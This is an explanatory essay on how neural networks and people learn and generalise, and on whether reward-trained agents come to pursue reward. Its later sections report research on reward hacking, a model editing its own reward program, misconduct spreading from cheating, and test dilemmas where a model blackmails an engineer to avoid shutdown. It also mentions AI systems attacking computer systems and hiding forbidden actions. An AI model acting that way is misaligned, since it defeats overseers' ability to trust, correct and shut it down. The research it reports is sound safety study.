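A model keeps far more detail about its current input than about its training data. Patel estimated that one version of the language model Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of training text, but holds about 320 kilobytes for each token of its current input, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares knowledge in the weights to a hazy memory of a book read a year ago, and compares the input to working memory. According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, places in-context learning between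 human short-term and long-term learning.

Patel's mapping is imperfect because pretraining also teaches a model things that people learn during their lives, such as the capital of France. People also learn in both ways, quickly from what is in front of them and slowly through practice. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) studies how the two interact.

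In one task, each coloured animal has a place on a five-by-five grid. The colour determines the column and the animal determines the row, or the other way round. A learner sees 9 of the 25 combinations and has to place the other 16. In an earlier study, 47 of 58 people could do this if they saw all the examples of one colour and then all those of one animal, compared with 36 of 60 if the examples were in a random order. A network that learned only by changing its weights could memorise the nine examples, but placed the new combinations badly. Unlike the people, it did better with a random order, because otherwise it forgot the first group of examples while learning the second.

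Russin and colleagues then trained a network on many similar tasks (12,000, according to Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning*). It learned to work out the rule of a new grid from the examples in its input, without changing its weights (in-context learning). It placed new combinations well and, like people, did better when the examples came in blocks. When the researchers rotated the grid so that no simple rule worked, in-context learning failed. The network then had to learn by changing its weights, and again did better when the examples came in random order.

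The researchers chose practice tasks that would encourage these habits, so the experiment shows that one network can learn in both ways, not that people acquire the two abilities in this way. But Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which had no special practice, also placed new combinations well and did better when the examples were grouped in blocks.

The two kinds of learning compete because weights change in response to errors. If Phil reads the amount of flour off a card every time he bakes, he makes no mistakes and may never learn it by heart. When Russin and colleagues blocked some of the network's access to the examples in its input, it made more errors, its weights changed more, and it later retained more without the examples. People who learn while their working memory is busy also learn more slowly but remember better afterwards.

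Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, found a similar trade-off in experiments with 530 people. Participants saw a picture in the middle of a ring of other pictures and numbers, and had to choose the matching number. They could memorise a number for each picture, or notice that the answer was always three places clockwise from the same picture in the ring. Those who had seen every picture the same number of times got 86% right with new pictures but only 7% when they had to rely on memory. Those who had mostly seen the same few pictures got 17% right with new pictures and 97% when relying on memory. Small networks with attention showed the same pattern. Unlike the networks, though, people benefited from seeing more varied examples early in training.

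All these people used both kinds of learning within their own lifetimes, whereas a released language model usually has only the in-context kind. This makes it similar to Henry Molaison, who could hold a conversation after his operation but soon forgot it. Even he could learn slowly through practice, though. In 1962 Brenda Milner reported that he got better over three days at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, although he never remembered having done it before.

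## Do skills learned by reinforcement carry over to new situations?

Practice made Henry Molaison better at tracing a star. If the skill generalised, it would also have made him better at tracing a house. Sutton considers generalisation a weak point of current methods. He told Patel that "gradient descent will not make you generalize well" because nothing in it favours solutions that also work in other situations.

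Patel replied that language models had gone from failing at basic arithmetic to solving Olympiad problems. Sutton wasn't persuaded, because nobody knows exactly what those models had been trained on. He also said that if only one solution fits the training problems, a system that finds it hasn't generalised. A fair test therefore has to control what the agent practises on, and include practice problems that can be solved both in ways that carry over to new situations and in ways that don't.

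### Why networks generalise at all

Experiments with image recognition meet both conditions. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave 50,000 small photographs random labels and trained a network on them. It learned every label, which it could do only by memorising. When they trained the same kind of network on the correct labels, it again fitted the training pictures perfectly. It could have done this by memorising alone, but it also classified about 86% of new pictures correctly.

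A network with two weights shows how gradient descent can lead to one solution when many fit the data. Suppose that whenever Phil makes tea, the kettle is on and there is steam, and the return is 1. The network has a weight for each of these two features and predicts the return by adding up the weights of the features present. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 fit his experience, but so do 10 for the kettle and −9 for steam. If both weights start at 0, each update changes them equally, so they end up at 0.5 each, which are the smallest weights that fit. When Phil later sees steam without a kettle, he values it at 0.5 rather than −9. Whether 0.5 is a good guess depends on where the steam is coming from.

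Other evidence suggests that much of the preference for solutions that generalise comes from the network rather than from gradient descent. In 2023 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues repeatedly drew random weights until a network fit a small set of training pictures. These networks did about as well on new pictures as networks trained by gradient descent. Sutton may therefore be largely right about gradient descent, but something in deep learning does favour such solutions. He could reply that researchers chose these network designs because they worked.

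The blog post *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021) argues that large amounts of varied data matter more than clever design, but that reinforcement learning is bad at absorbing such data. A supervised learner can get a correct answer for each example, while an agent may need many attempts at each task just to estimate how well it is doing.

### New levels of the same game

Atari research usually tests agents on the same games they practised, so it can't distinguish a general skill from a memorised route. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a program generates as many levels as researchers want. The player starts on the left, avoids obstacles and is rewarded only for collecting a coin at the right-hand end. The team trained agents on different numbers of levels, for 256 million steps each, and tested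 them on new levels. The table shows how often the agents got the coin.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

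With 100 levels, both networks did almost perfectly in training but failed a third of the new levels. The gap nearly disappeared with 16,000 levels, presumably because memorising so many is harder than learning to jump over obstacles. With 500 levels, the two networks had almost the same training score, but the larger one did about 10 points better on new levels. The choice of network therefore affected which solution training found, which bears on Sutton's claim. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones, which prevents it from relying on a fixed sequence of moves, helped more than standard techniques for preventing memorisation.

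*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to 16 games, together called Procgen. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In another experiment, the agents always played the same levels in the same order, much as they do in Atari games. They became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing general.

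In many of the games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels even raised the agents' scores on the training levels themselves. Cobbe and colleagues think the easier levels taught skills that helped with harder ones.

### Learning to adapt

All these agents had to succeed on a new level without practising it, whereas a person facing an unfamiliar task can usually try a few things first. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) trained an agent called AdA to use such attempts well.

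AdA acts in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task has a goal and some rules about objects. For example, when a yellow sphere touches a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The agent often can't see some of the rules, so it has to experiment. A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world resets but the agent keeps its memory. During training, AdA got up to six trials at each task. An agent that remembers which combinations failed will collect more reward in later trials, so reinforcement learning encourages it to experiment and remember. After training, the weights stay fixed and all adaptation happens in the memory, as in a language model's in-context learning.

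On 1,000 new tasks, extra trials improved AdA's results more than 80% of the time. The team also compared AdA with people on 30 tasks designed by hand. Both improved over a few minutes, and AdA improved at least as steeply on most tasks, though the people reported that the game lagged, which may have lowered their scores. People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA couldn't. Such situations were extremely rare in its training. So AdA's ability to adapt carried over to new combinations of familiar elements, but not to every new kind of problem.

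AdA acquired this ability over 100 billion training steps, equivalent to at least a century of play, on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. Agents trained on a pool of 200 million tasks did worse, especially those with larger networks. The training also relied on an automatic method for choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard. Agents trained on randomly chosen tasks adapted much less well.

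Later projects followed the same approach in other worlds. In Kinetix, introduced by Michael Matthews and colleagues in 2024, an agent practised on millions of randomly generated physics puzzles and could then solve some human-designed puzzles without further training. DeepMind's SIMA 2, from 2025, started from the company's Gemini model and could follow instructions in some video games it hadn't trained on. By late 2026 the most impressive adaptation to unfamiliar games came from language models, including those that scored close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Their ability to adapt also came from very broad training, but most of the variety in that training came from human text rather than generated worlds.

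### When the rules change

For language models, reinforcement learning can be compared directly with supervised fine-tuning. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used two tasks to do this. The first was a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but the test instructions changed their values to 11, 12 and 13. The second task was to follow directions through a city. The model practised with compass directions, such as "north", and then had to use "left" and "right".

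The researchers first gave a model some supervised training, then continued with one method or the other, using the same amount of computation for each. They also tested changes in what the model saw.

| What changed | Before | After reinforcement learning | After more supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of face cards | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Black cards to red cards | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
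| Compass directions to left and right | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| New York to cities worldwide | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The third row counts correct steps, and the others count completed tasks. Reinforcement learning improved performance in every case, while further supervised training reduced it. But some of the results are weaker than the title suggests. After reinforcement learning, the model still failed 85% of the card problems with the new values. Its success also depended on being able to revise its answer after a program had checked it. When training allowed ten checks, performance under the new rule rose by about 6 points, compared with half a point when it allowed one.

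Reinforcement learning also needed the supervised training that came before it. Without it, the model rambled so much that the program couldn't find an answer to reward. But after too much supervised training, the model kept applying the old rule, and reinforcement learning couldn't correct this.

Supervised training may have done badly partly because the instructions never varied, so the model could learn the task without using them. In 2025 Xiaofeng Lin and colleagues varied the instructions during supervised training on the same card game, and the model then performed well under new rules. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the difference mainly to the data, and proposes narrowing it by filtering the supervised examples. Similarly, the agents in the game-level experiments generalized better once their training varied more.

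### New abilities or more reliable ones?

A model that gets more answers right after reinforcement learning may have learned something new, or it may have become better at using what it already knew. To distinguish these, researchers let a model try each problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems that it solves at least once in k attempts. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, then

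pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem in 5% of its attempts and another in 2%. Reinforcement learning raises the first success rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0%. The average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 3.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both at least once, while the trained model can solve only the first. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) therefore falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

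In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-weight model and tested it on 821 mathematics problems it hadn't practised.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
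| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement came in the first 150 steps, with almost no loss of coverage. The next 300 steps added only 3 points to pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. In another test with 30 competition problems, the original model solved 23 at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the original also solved.

One objection is that many attempts allow lucky guesses. Answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem would have a 64% chance of including the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, and usually found at least one valid solution. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

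AlphaGo Zero and DQN started from random weights and kept finding new strategies. A language model, by contrast, needs pretraining to get any reward, but that pretraining also determines which answers it tries, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen those answers.

#### What the replies found

An overall score can hide gains that losses cancel out. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that the model learned to solve some that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. As training continued, however, it became unable to solve more and more of the problems it could solve before. Restricting updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult tests. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems a model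 can no longer solve after training, though its evidence comes from one family of models and two mathematics tests.

The result also depends on how familiar the subject is. In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for an unusually long time on a wide range of tasks. It learned to solve some logic puzzles that the original model failed on every attempt. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation based partly on an experiment with handwritten digits. They pretrained a network on a collection in which some digits were much rarer than others, then rewarded it for naming digits correctly. Coverage shrank in this network, but not in one that started from random weights. Training mainly on the rare digits increased coverage until the network began to forget the common ones.

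Nguyen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changes language models' internal features very little, so the models improve fastest on problems that those features already suit. Training on hard problems expands what a model can do, but slowly, and the model may forget how to solve easier ones. This forgetting can hide the gains in mathematics, which these models already know well, but the gains are visible in unfamiliar subjects, where there is little to forget.

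Other studies looked at what the training changes. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model began to get right after reinforcement learning. Before the training, the model could already solve each of them within 64 attempts. Short training mostly taught it to format its answers correctly, while longer training modestly improved its reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed which answers a model gave, but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally.

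*Select and Improve* (2026) taught some models to reason forwards from the given facts, others to reason backwards from the question, and others to do both. Each strategy suited a different type of problem. Reinforcement learning helped the models extend what they knew from problems of 2–5 steps to problems of 6–9 steps. But the models that knew only one strategy didn't invent the other, and they stopped improving at about 60% accuracy for forward reasoning and 50% for backward reasoning. Models that knew both learned when to use each and did much better.

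In long tasks, a new ability becomes hard to distinguish from a more reliable one. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each right 90% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts, so its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts is below 1%. If training raises its reliability to 99% per step, it will succeed on 37% of single attempts. By the pass@256 measure, the model has gained a new ability, although it has only become more reliable at steps it could already do. Such gains in reliability may have contributed a lot to the mathematical discoveries of late 2026, but the companies haven't published the comparisons with their pretrained models that would show this.

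### How far people's skills carry over

Like the agents in these studies, people often fail to apply what they have learned where it is relevant. Thorndike, who had studied cats in puzzle boxes, tested this with Robert Woodworth in 1901. After people practised estimating the areas of rectangles, they had improved much less at judging other shapes and larger sizes than at judging the rectangles. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only as far as the two share specific elements. Many teachers at the time believed instead that subjects such as Latin trained the mind in general.

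Expertise can be just as specific. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master replaced about 16 pieces correctly when the position came from a real game, and a beginner about 4. When the pieces stood at random, the master did no better than the beginner. In 1996 Fernand Gobet and Simon combined 13 studies and found that strong players have a small advantage with random positions, perhaps because a few familiar patterns occur by chance. But years of chess had not given the master a better memory in general.

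In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme analysed 87 publications on training working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it. People improved at similar memory tasks, but they did not reliably improve at reasoning, reading or arithmetic compared with people who had spent the time on another activity. Companies have nonetheless sold memory exercises as a way to become more intelligent. A 2019 analysis by Giovanni Sala and colleagues, which also covered video games, music and chess, found almost no benefit for skills unlike those practised, after allowing for placebo effects and unpublished failures.

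What people learn over years of varied education may carry over more widely. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of schooling raises IQ scores by 1 to 5 points. Some of that gain could come from skills the tests directly use.

People can also know a solution and fail to apply it, like the pretrained models that could solve a problem in one attempt out of 64. In the early 1980s Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy healthy tissue. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of students found it, compared with about 30% of those who had first read about a general who split his army to attack a fortress along several roads. The figure rose to about 75% when the researchers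 told students who had read the story that it might help.

Within a familiar domain, though, people can generalise from very few examples. Wu, Meder and Schulz (2024), in *Unifying principles of generalization*, describe a long dispute over how they do it. Some psychologists thought people form explicit rules, such as that a sandwich is food between two pieces of bread. People can combine rules and apply them immediately to things they have never seen, but the sandwich rule excludes open sandwiches. Others thought people compare new things with ones they remember. Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that the chance of responding to two things the same way falls exponentially as they become less similar. Phil's small network generalised by similarity, since milk and tea shared a weight.

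Wu and colleagues report that most researchers now favour a combination. In one influential version, a person considers many possible rules at once and gives more weight to narrow ones that fit the examples. Suppose Phil's flatmate shows him what is safe to microwave by picking a safe item at random, and it is a white mug. The kitchen has 40 pieces of crockery, including 10 white mugs, and Phil at first thinks it equally likely that only the white mugs are safe or that everything is. The flatmate had a 1 in 10 chance of picking that mug under the narrow rule and 1 in 40 under the broad one, so the narrow rule is now four times as likely as the broad one. Phil should therefore give a blue bowl a 20% chance of being safe. If two more random picks are also white mugs, the narrow rule becomes 4³, or 64, times as likely, and the bowl's chance falls to about 1.5%.

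Every good morning with milk raised Phil's network's estimate for tea, whereas being shown three white mugs makes a person less willing to microwave the bowl. The person's inference is reasonable only because someone chose the examples from things that are safe to microwave. If Phil had just tried the nearest mug three times, he would have learned nothing about the bowl.

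## Does an agent trained on reward come to pursue reward?

An agent can keep all its skills in a new situation and use them to pursue something its designers never wanted. What it pursues can differ from the reward it trained on, although people often use that reward to predict what it will pursue.

Suppose a robot is learning to put litter in a bin, and a person presses a button whenever it succeeds. Each press sends a reward of 1 to the program that trains the robot. That reward is only a number in the formula that changes the robot's weights. It strengthens behaviour, such as looking for crisp packets and picking them up. The robot's goal, if it has one, is the outcome it keeps working towards when circumstances change. This could be litter in the bin, a clean floor, a press of the button or the number itself. The robot could also have no goal in this sense and simply react to crisp packets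 it sees.

Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise reward, which is a fair description of what training does to an agent but leaves open what the trained agent is trying to do.

### Turner's argument

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward usually won't become an agent's main goal. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without the task over the task without reward. The robot would be one if it pressed the button instead of picking up litter whenever it couldn't do both.

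Turner starts with the policy-gradient update, which makes the actions that led to a reward more likely in similar situations. The update doesn't give the network any information that reward exists. In many experiments the network receives only an image of its surroundings, and the reward goes straight to the training program.

The update also acts on whatever the network was doing at the time. While the robot tidies up, its network is processing information about crisp packets and the position of its gripper, so the reward strengthens that processing. It doesn't strengthen any processing about the button, because the network isn't doing any. Turner points out that if the room happened to have blue walls, nobody would expect the robot to end up pursuing them.

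Suppose the robot later works out what the button does. Turner thinks the robot would use its existing goals to decide whether to press it. If the robot wants litter in the bin, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would gradually make the robot want to press buttons, and the litter would stay on the floor.

One reply is that training should produce agents that want reward, because it selects agents that get a lot of it. Turner answers that if reward always comes with litter in the bin, training selects just as strongly for agents that want litter in the bin. Similarly, evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but they didn't come to pursue that as a goal.

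Another reply is that certain algorithms have been proven to eventually find the policy with the most reward, which might well involve pressing the button. But the proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. If the robot has a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing the button at each step, there is a 99.9% chance that it never does so in a million steps of training, in which case reward can't strengthen that action.

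Turner added a note in 2023 that limits the argument to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which change the policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world.

### How reward could become the goal

The argument is weaker if the robot can reach the button early in training. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current with a lever. Some pressed it hundreds of times an hour. In a 1965 study by Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy, some hungry rats chose the stimulation over food they needed to survive. The stimulation made the rats more likely to press the lever again, without their having to understand anything about reward. Turner accepts that a robot that hits its button by chance would learn to hit it more often, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

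A language model may not need to find the button by chance, because it has trained on text about reinforcement learning, test programs and cheating before it receives its first reward. If it reasons about how a program will score its answer, and the answer scores well, training strengthens that kind of reasoning. Turner has since acknowledged overlooking this in 2022, and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, though still not the default.

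Training on a wide range of tasks could also lead an agent to pursue reward. A robot that only tidies up can succeed by wanting litter to be in the bin. A model that practises programming, mathematics and letter-writing can't succeed at every task by wanting any one thing in the world, but thinking about what the scorer will reward helps with each of them.

Agents that plan are a clearer exception. EfficientZero, the Atari agent described earlier, learns to predict rewards and searches for the moves with the best predicted outcome, so it explicitly optimises predicted reward. But in the robot's experience, litter in the bin and a press of the button have always come together, so a network could learn to predict reward from either. If it predicts reward from litter in the bin, the robot will plan to tidy up even when nobody is at the button, whereas if it predicts reward from the button, the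 robot will plan to press it. A planning agent's goal therefore also depends on how its predictions generalise.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested which of two possible goals agents pursue when the goals call for different actions. They used CoinRun, the coin-collecting game described earlier. The coin gave a reward of 10 and always lay against a wall at the right end of the level. The agents trained with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps.

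The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agents kept their skills but used them to pursue something that had matched the intended goal only in training.

Nothing in the training objective could have prevented this. In training, an agent that seeks the coin and one that seeks the end of the level take the same route to the same place. The discount factor was 0.999, so if the route takes 100 steps, both get a return of 10 × 0.999⁹⁹, or about 9.06. Their average reward would also be the same, as would any other score based on the rewards they collect. More levels of the same kind wouldn't help, because the coin would be in the same place in all of them.

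The network and the learning procedure therefore determine how much value the agent assigns to the wall and how much to the coin. Suppose a small value network has one weight for each. The wall takes up more of the screen, so it produces a signal of 3 while the coin produces a signal of 1. Both weights start at 0, and each update changes them in proportion to their signals. By the time the network predicts the correct total of 10, the weights are 3 and 1, so the wall contributes 3 × 3 = 9 and the coin contributes 1. If the coin then moves to the middle of the level, the network will value the wall nine times as much as the coin.

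The critic in the real agents seems to have learned something similar. When Langosco and colleagues checked it on 950 images, its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. But the policy, trained on the same reward for collecting coins, had learned to move right. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic gave the highest value to the position just in front of it. The agent still went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there.

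Agents can collect coins by accident, which can hide this problem. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. Suppose an agent that ignores the coin still hits a moved coin 55% of the time. It then misses 45% of the coins in 2% of the levels, which lowers its average reward by 0.09 out of 10 per level. The loss is small, but it means training now favours going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level if the coins in training were spread over only the last fifth of it. More varied training levels can fix the problem,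 but the designers have to realise what to vary.

It isn't always clear what the right goal would be. In another of Langosco and colleagues' tests, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. The designers might have wanted it to seek yellow things or to seek lines, and its training was equally consistent with both.

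Agents can also come to pursue something that was only a means to a reward. In a maze with keys and chests, an agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all, even though half were useless.

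An agent that always runs right may have no goal, so Langosco and colleagues propose a way to test for one. They compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if it were following a fixed rule about what to do beside a wall or an open square. In tests on artificial paths through a small grid, a path to the goal's former location had a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed. For a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route, the probability was about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and it uses only behaviour, so it can't show that a network represents a goal internally.

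### Rats and spoiled food

Psychologists have a simpler way to distinguish a goal from a habit. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, they fed some of the rats the pellets and made those rats ill afterwards. When those rats returned to the lever, they pressed it less than rats that still liked the pellets. The lever delivered no food during this test, so the rats couldn't have learned there that pressing had become a bad idea. They must have known that the lever produced pellets and combined this with what they had since learned about the pellets.

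The result depends on how much the rats have practised. In 1982 Adams reported that rats stopped pressing a lever for spoiled food if they had earned 100 pellets in training, but not if they had earned 500. After the longer training, they pressed about as much as rats whose food was still good, because pressing had become a habit that no longer depended on what it produced.

A Q-learning agent would behave like the second group however little it had practised. Suppose it estimates the value of pressing the lever at 1, and the food's value then falls to −1 while the agent is away from the lever. The estimate stays at 1 because the agent updates it only after pressing the lever. An agent that plans with a model would predict that pressing produces food it no longer values, and would stop immediately. This fits evidence from Daw and colleagues that people use a mixture of the two kinds of learning.

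Habits of this kind are harder to produce in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues found that, after several days of training, people kept pressing a button for a snack they were already full of. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which longer training did not make people's actions more habitual.

The rats that stopped pressing provide some support for Turner. Dopamine may have taught them to press the lever, but they seem to have been working for the food. The test can't rule out that they wanted the pleasure of eating it, since illness spoils both. The rats that kept pressing weren't pursuing the food or the pleasure. So an animal that learns from reward can end up with a goal in the world or with no goal for that action, depending partly on how long it trains.

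If Langosco and colleagues had made the coin worth −10 after training, their agents would have behaved as before, because the agents' weights were fixed and they couldn't observe the reward. A language model's weights are usually fixed too, but it can read in its instructions that the reward has changed, and may then act differently.

### When language models cheat

Language models often find ways to get high reward that their designers didn't intend, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model that is rewarded whenever its program passes some tests may write a program that recognises those tests and prints the expected answers. The problem with the coin was different, because the reward was correct and the agents missed it by running past. Varied training helped in CoinRun because the reward measured exactly what the designers wanted. If the reward instead measures whether programs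 pass tests, more variety will favour passing tests over writing good programs wherever the two differ.

Reward hacking doesn't show that a model's goal is reward, because the model may have learned to treat passing the tests as the task, just as the CoinRun agents treated reaching the end as the task. The model's written reasoning doesn't settle this either, since a statement that it needs a high score may only mean that it should do well. Written reasoning may also become scarcer, as Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

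A more direct test is to let a model change its own reward. In a 2024 study by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, a model was trained on a series of tasks on which it could cheat, then given access to the program that calculated its reward. It altered the program in well under 1% of trials. Turner takes the low rate as support for his view. But a comparison model without this training never altered the program in 100,000 trials, so the cheating did carry over from the earlier tasks, although rarely.

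Learning to cheat can also lead a model to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks like those the company uses in training. The model also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, for example by deceiving people or undermining safety research. When the researchers changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still learned to cheat, but its other misconduct became much less common.

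The reward and the cheating were much the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference. One explanation is that a pretrained model has learned to imitate many kinds of character, and training changes which kind it is likely to play. Suppose 99% of these characters are honest and 1% are dishonest. When the instructions ask for a working program, an honest character cheats 1% of the time and a dishonest one 50% of the time. After one instance of cheating, the probability that the character is dishonest rises from 1% to 34%. If the instructions permit cheating and both kinds of character do it 90% of the time, the probability stays at 1%. Training doesn't literally carry out this calculation, but the example resembles Phil's inference from the white mugs, where what he could conclude depended on how his flatmate had chosen them.

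OpenAI found more direct evidence for this explanation by looking inside models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training on bad behaviour. In these models, a pattern of internal activity associated with a misaligned character had become stronger. Misconduct became more common when researchers artificially strengthened this pattern and less common when they weakened it. A little further training on good examples could reverse the change, even if those examples were unrelated to the original bad ones.

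Training on reward hacking doesn't always lead to broader misalignment, though. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking that still scored 0% on the main test of misalignment. However, a pattern associated with a toxic character became more active in this model, so the training may have had an effect that the test was too coarse to detect.

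### Teaching the reasons

If the same behaviour can go with different characters, demonstrating good behaviour may not be enough to produce a good character. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of further training and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three dilemmas.

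| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The AI refused to do wrong in all the examples in the second and third rows, but the examples that included its reasons worked much better. The advice worked as well as the largest set of examples with about a twenty-eighth of the text, even though the model was advising someone rather than facing a dilemma itself. It also produced the best overall result on a broader check for misconduct, where training on dilemmas close to the test did not reduce misconduct. The quality of the advice was crucial. When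 the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), misconduct was 19%.

These experiments mostly used supervised training, though Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same dilemmas in reinforcement learning. They conclude that rewards were not the main cause of the blackmail. They think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories, because its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

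*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports an even closer parallel to the coin experiment. Two models were first trained on different documents about the principles they should follow, then given identical training on how to behave. As with the coin, the later training was consistent with more than one set of values, and the models adopted different values because of the earlier documents.

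Rewarding good behaviour in some situations can also improve a model's behaviour in others. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. Compared with a model given the same amount of ordinary training, the resulting model did better on 44 of 53 tests and significantly worse on three. When all the new conversations were about health, the model still cheated less on programming tasks.

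Lindsey was less optimistic in a December 2026 post, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These observations are compatible with the results from Jagadeesh and colleagues, because a model can improve on most of 53 tests and still misbehave in a situation that none of them covers. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack its rewards if its training tasks encouraged hacking.

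## Can human development predict the values of a trained agent?

Researchers can test only the agents they have, so many people use the origins of human values to predict what later, more powerful agents will pursue. Two comparisons lead to nearly opposite forecasts. Some people compare training with evolution, which favoured reproduction but produced people who use contraception. Others compare it with childhood, in which people mostly pick up values close to the ones around them.

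### Genes and contraception

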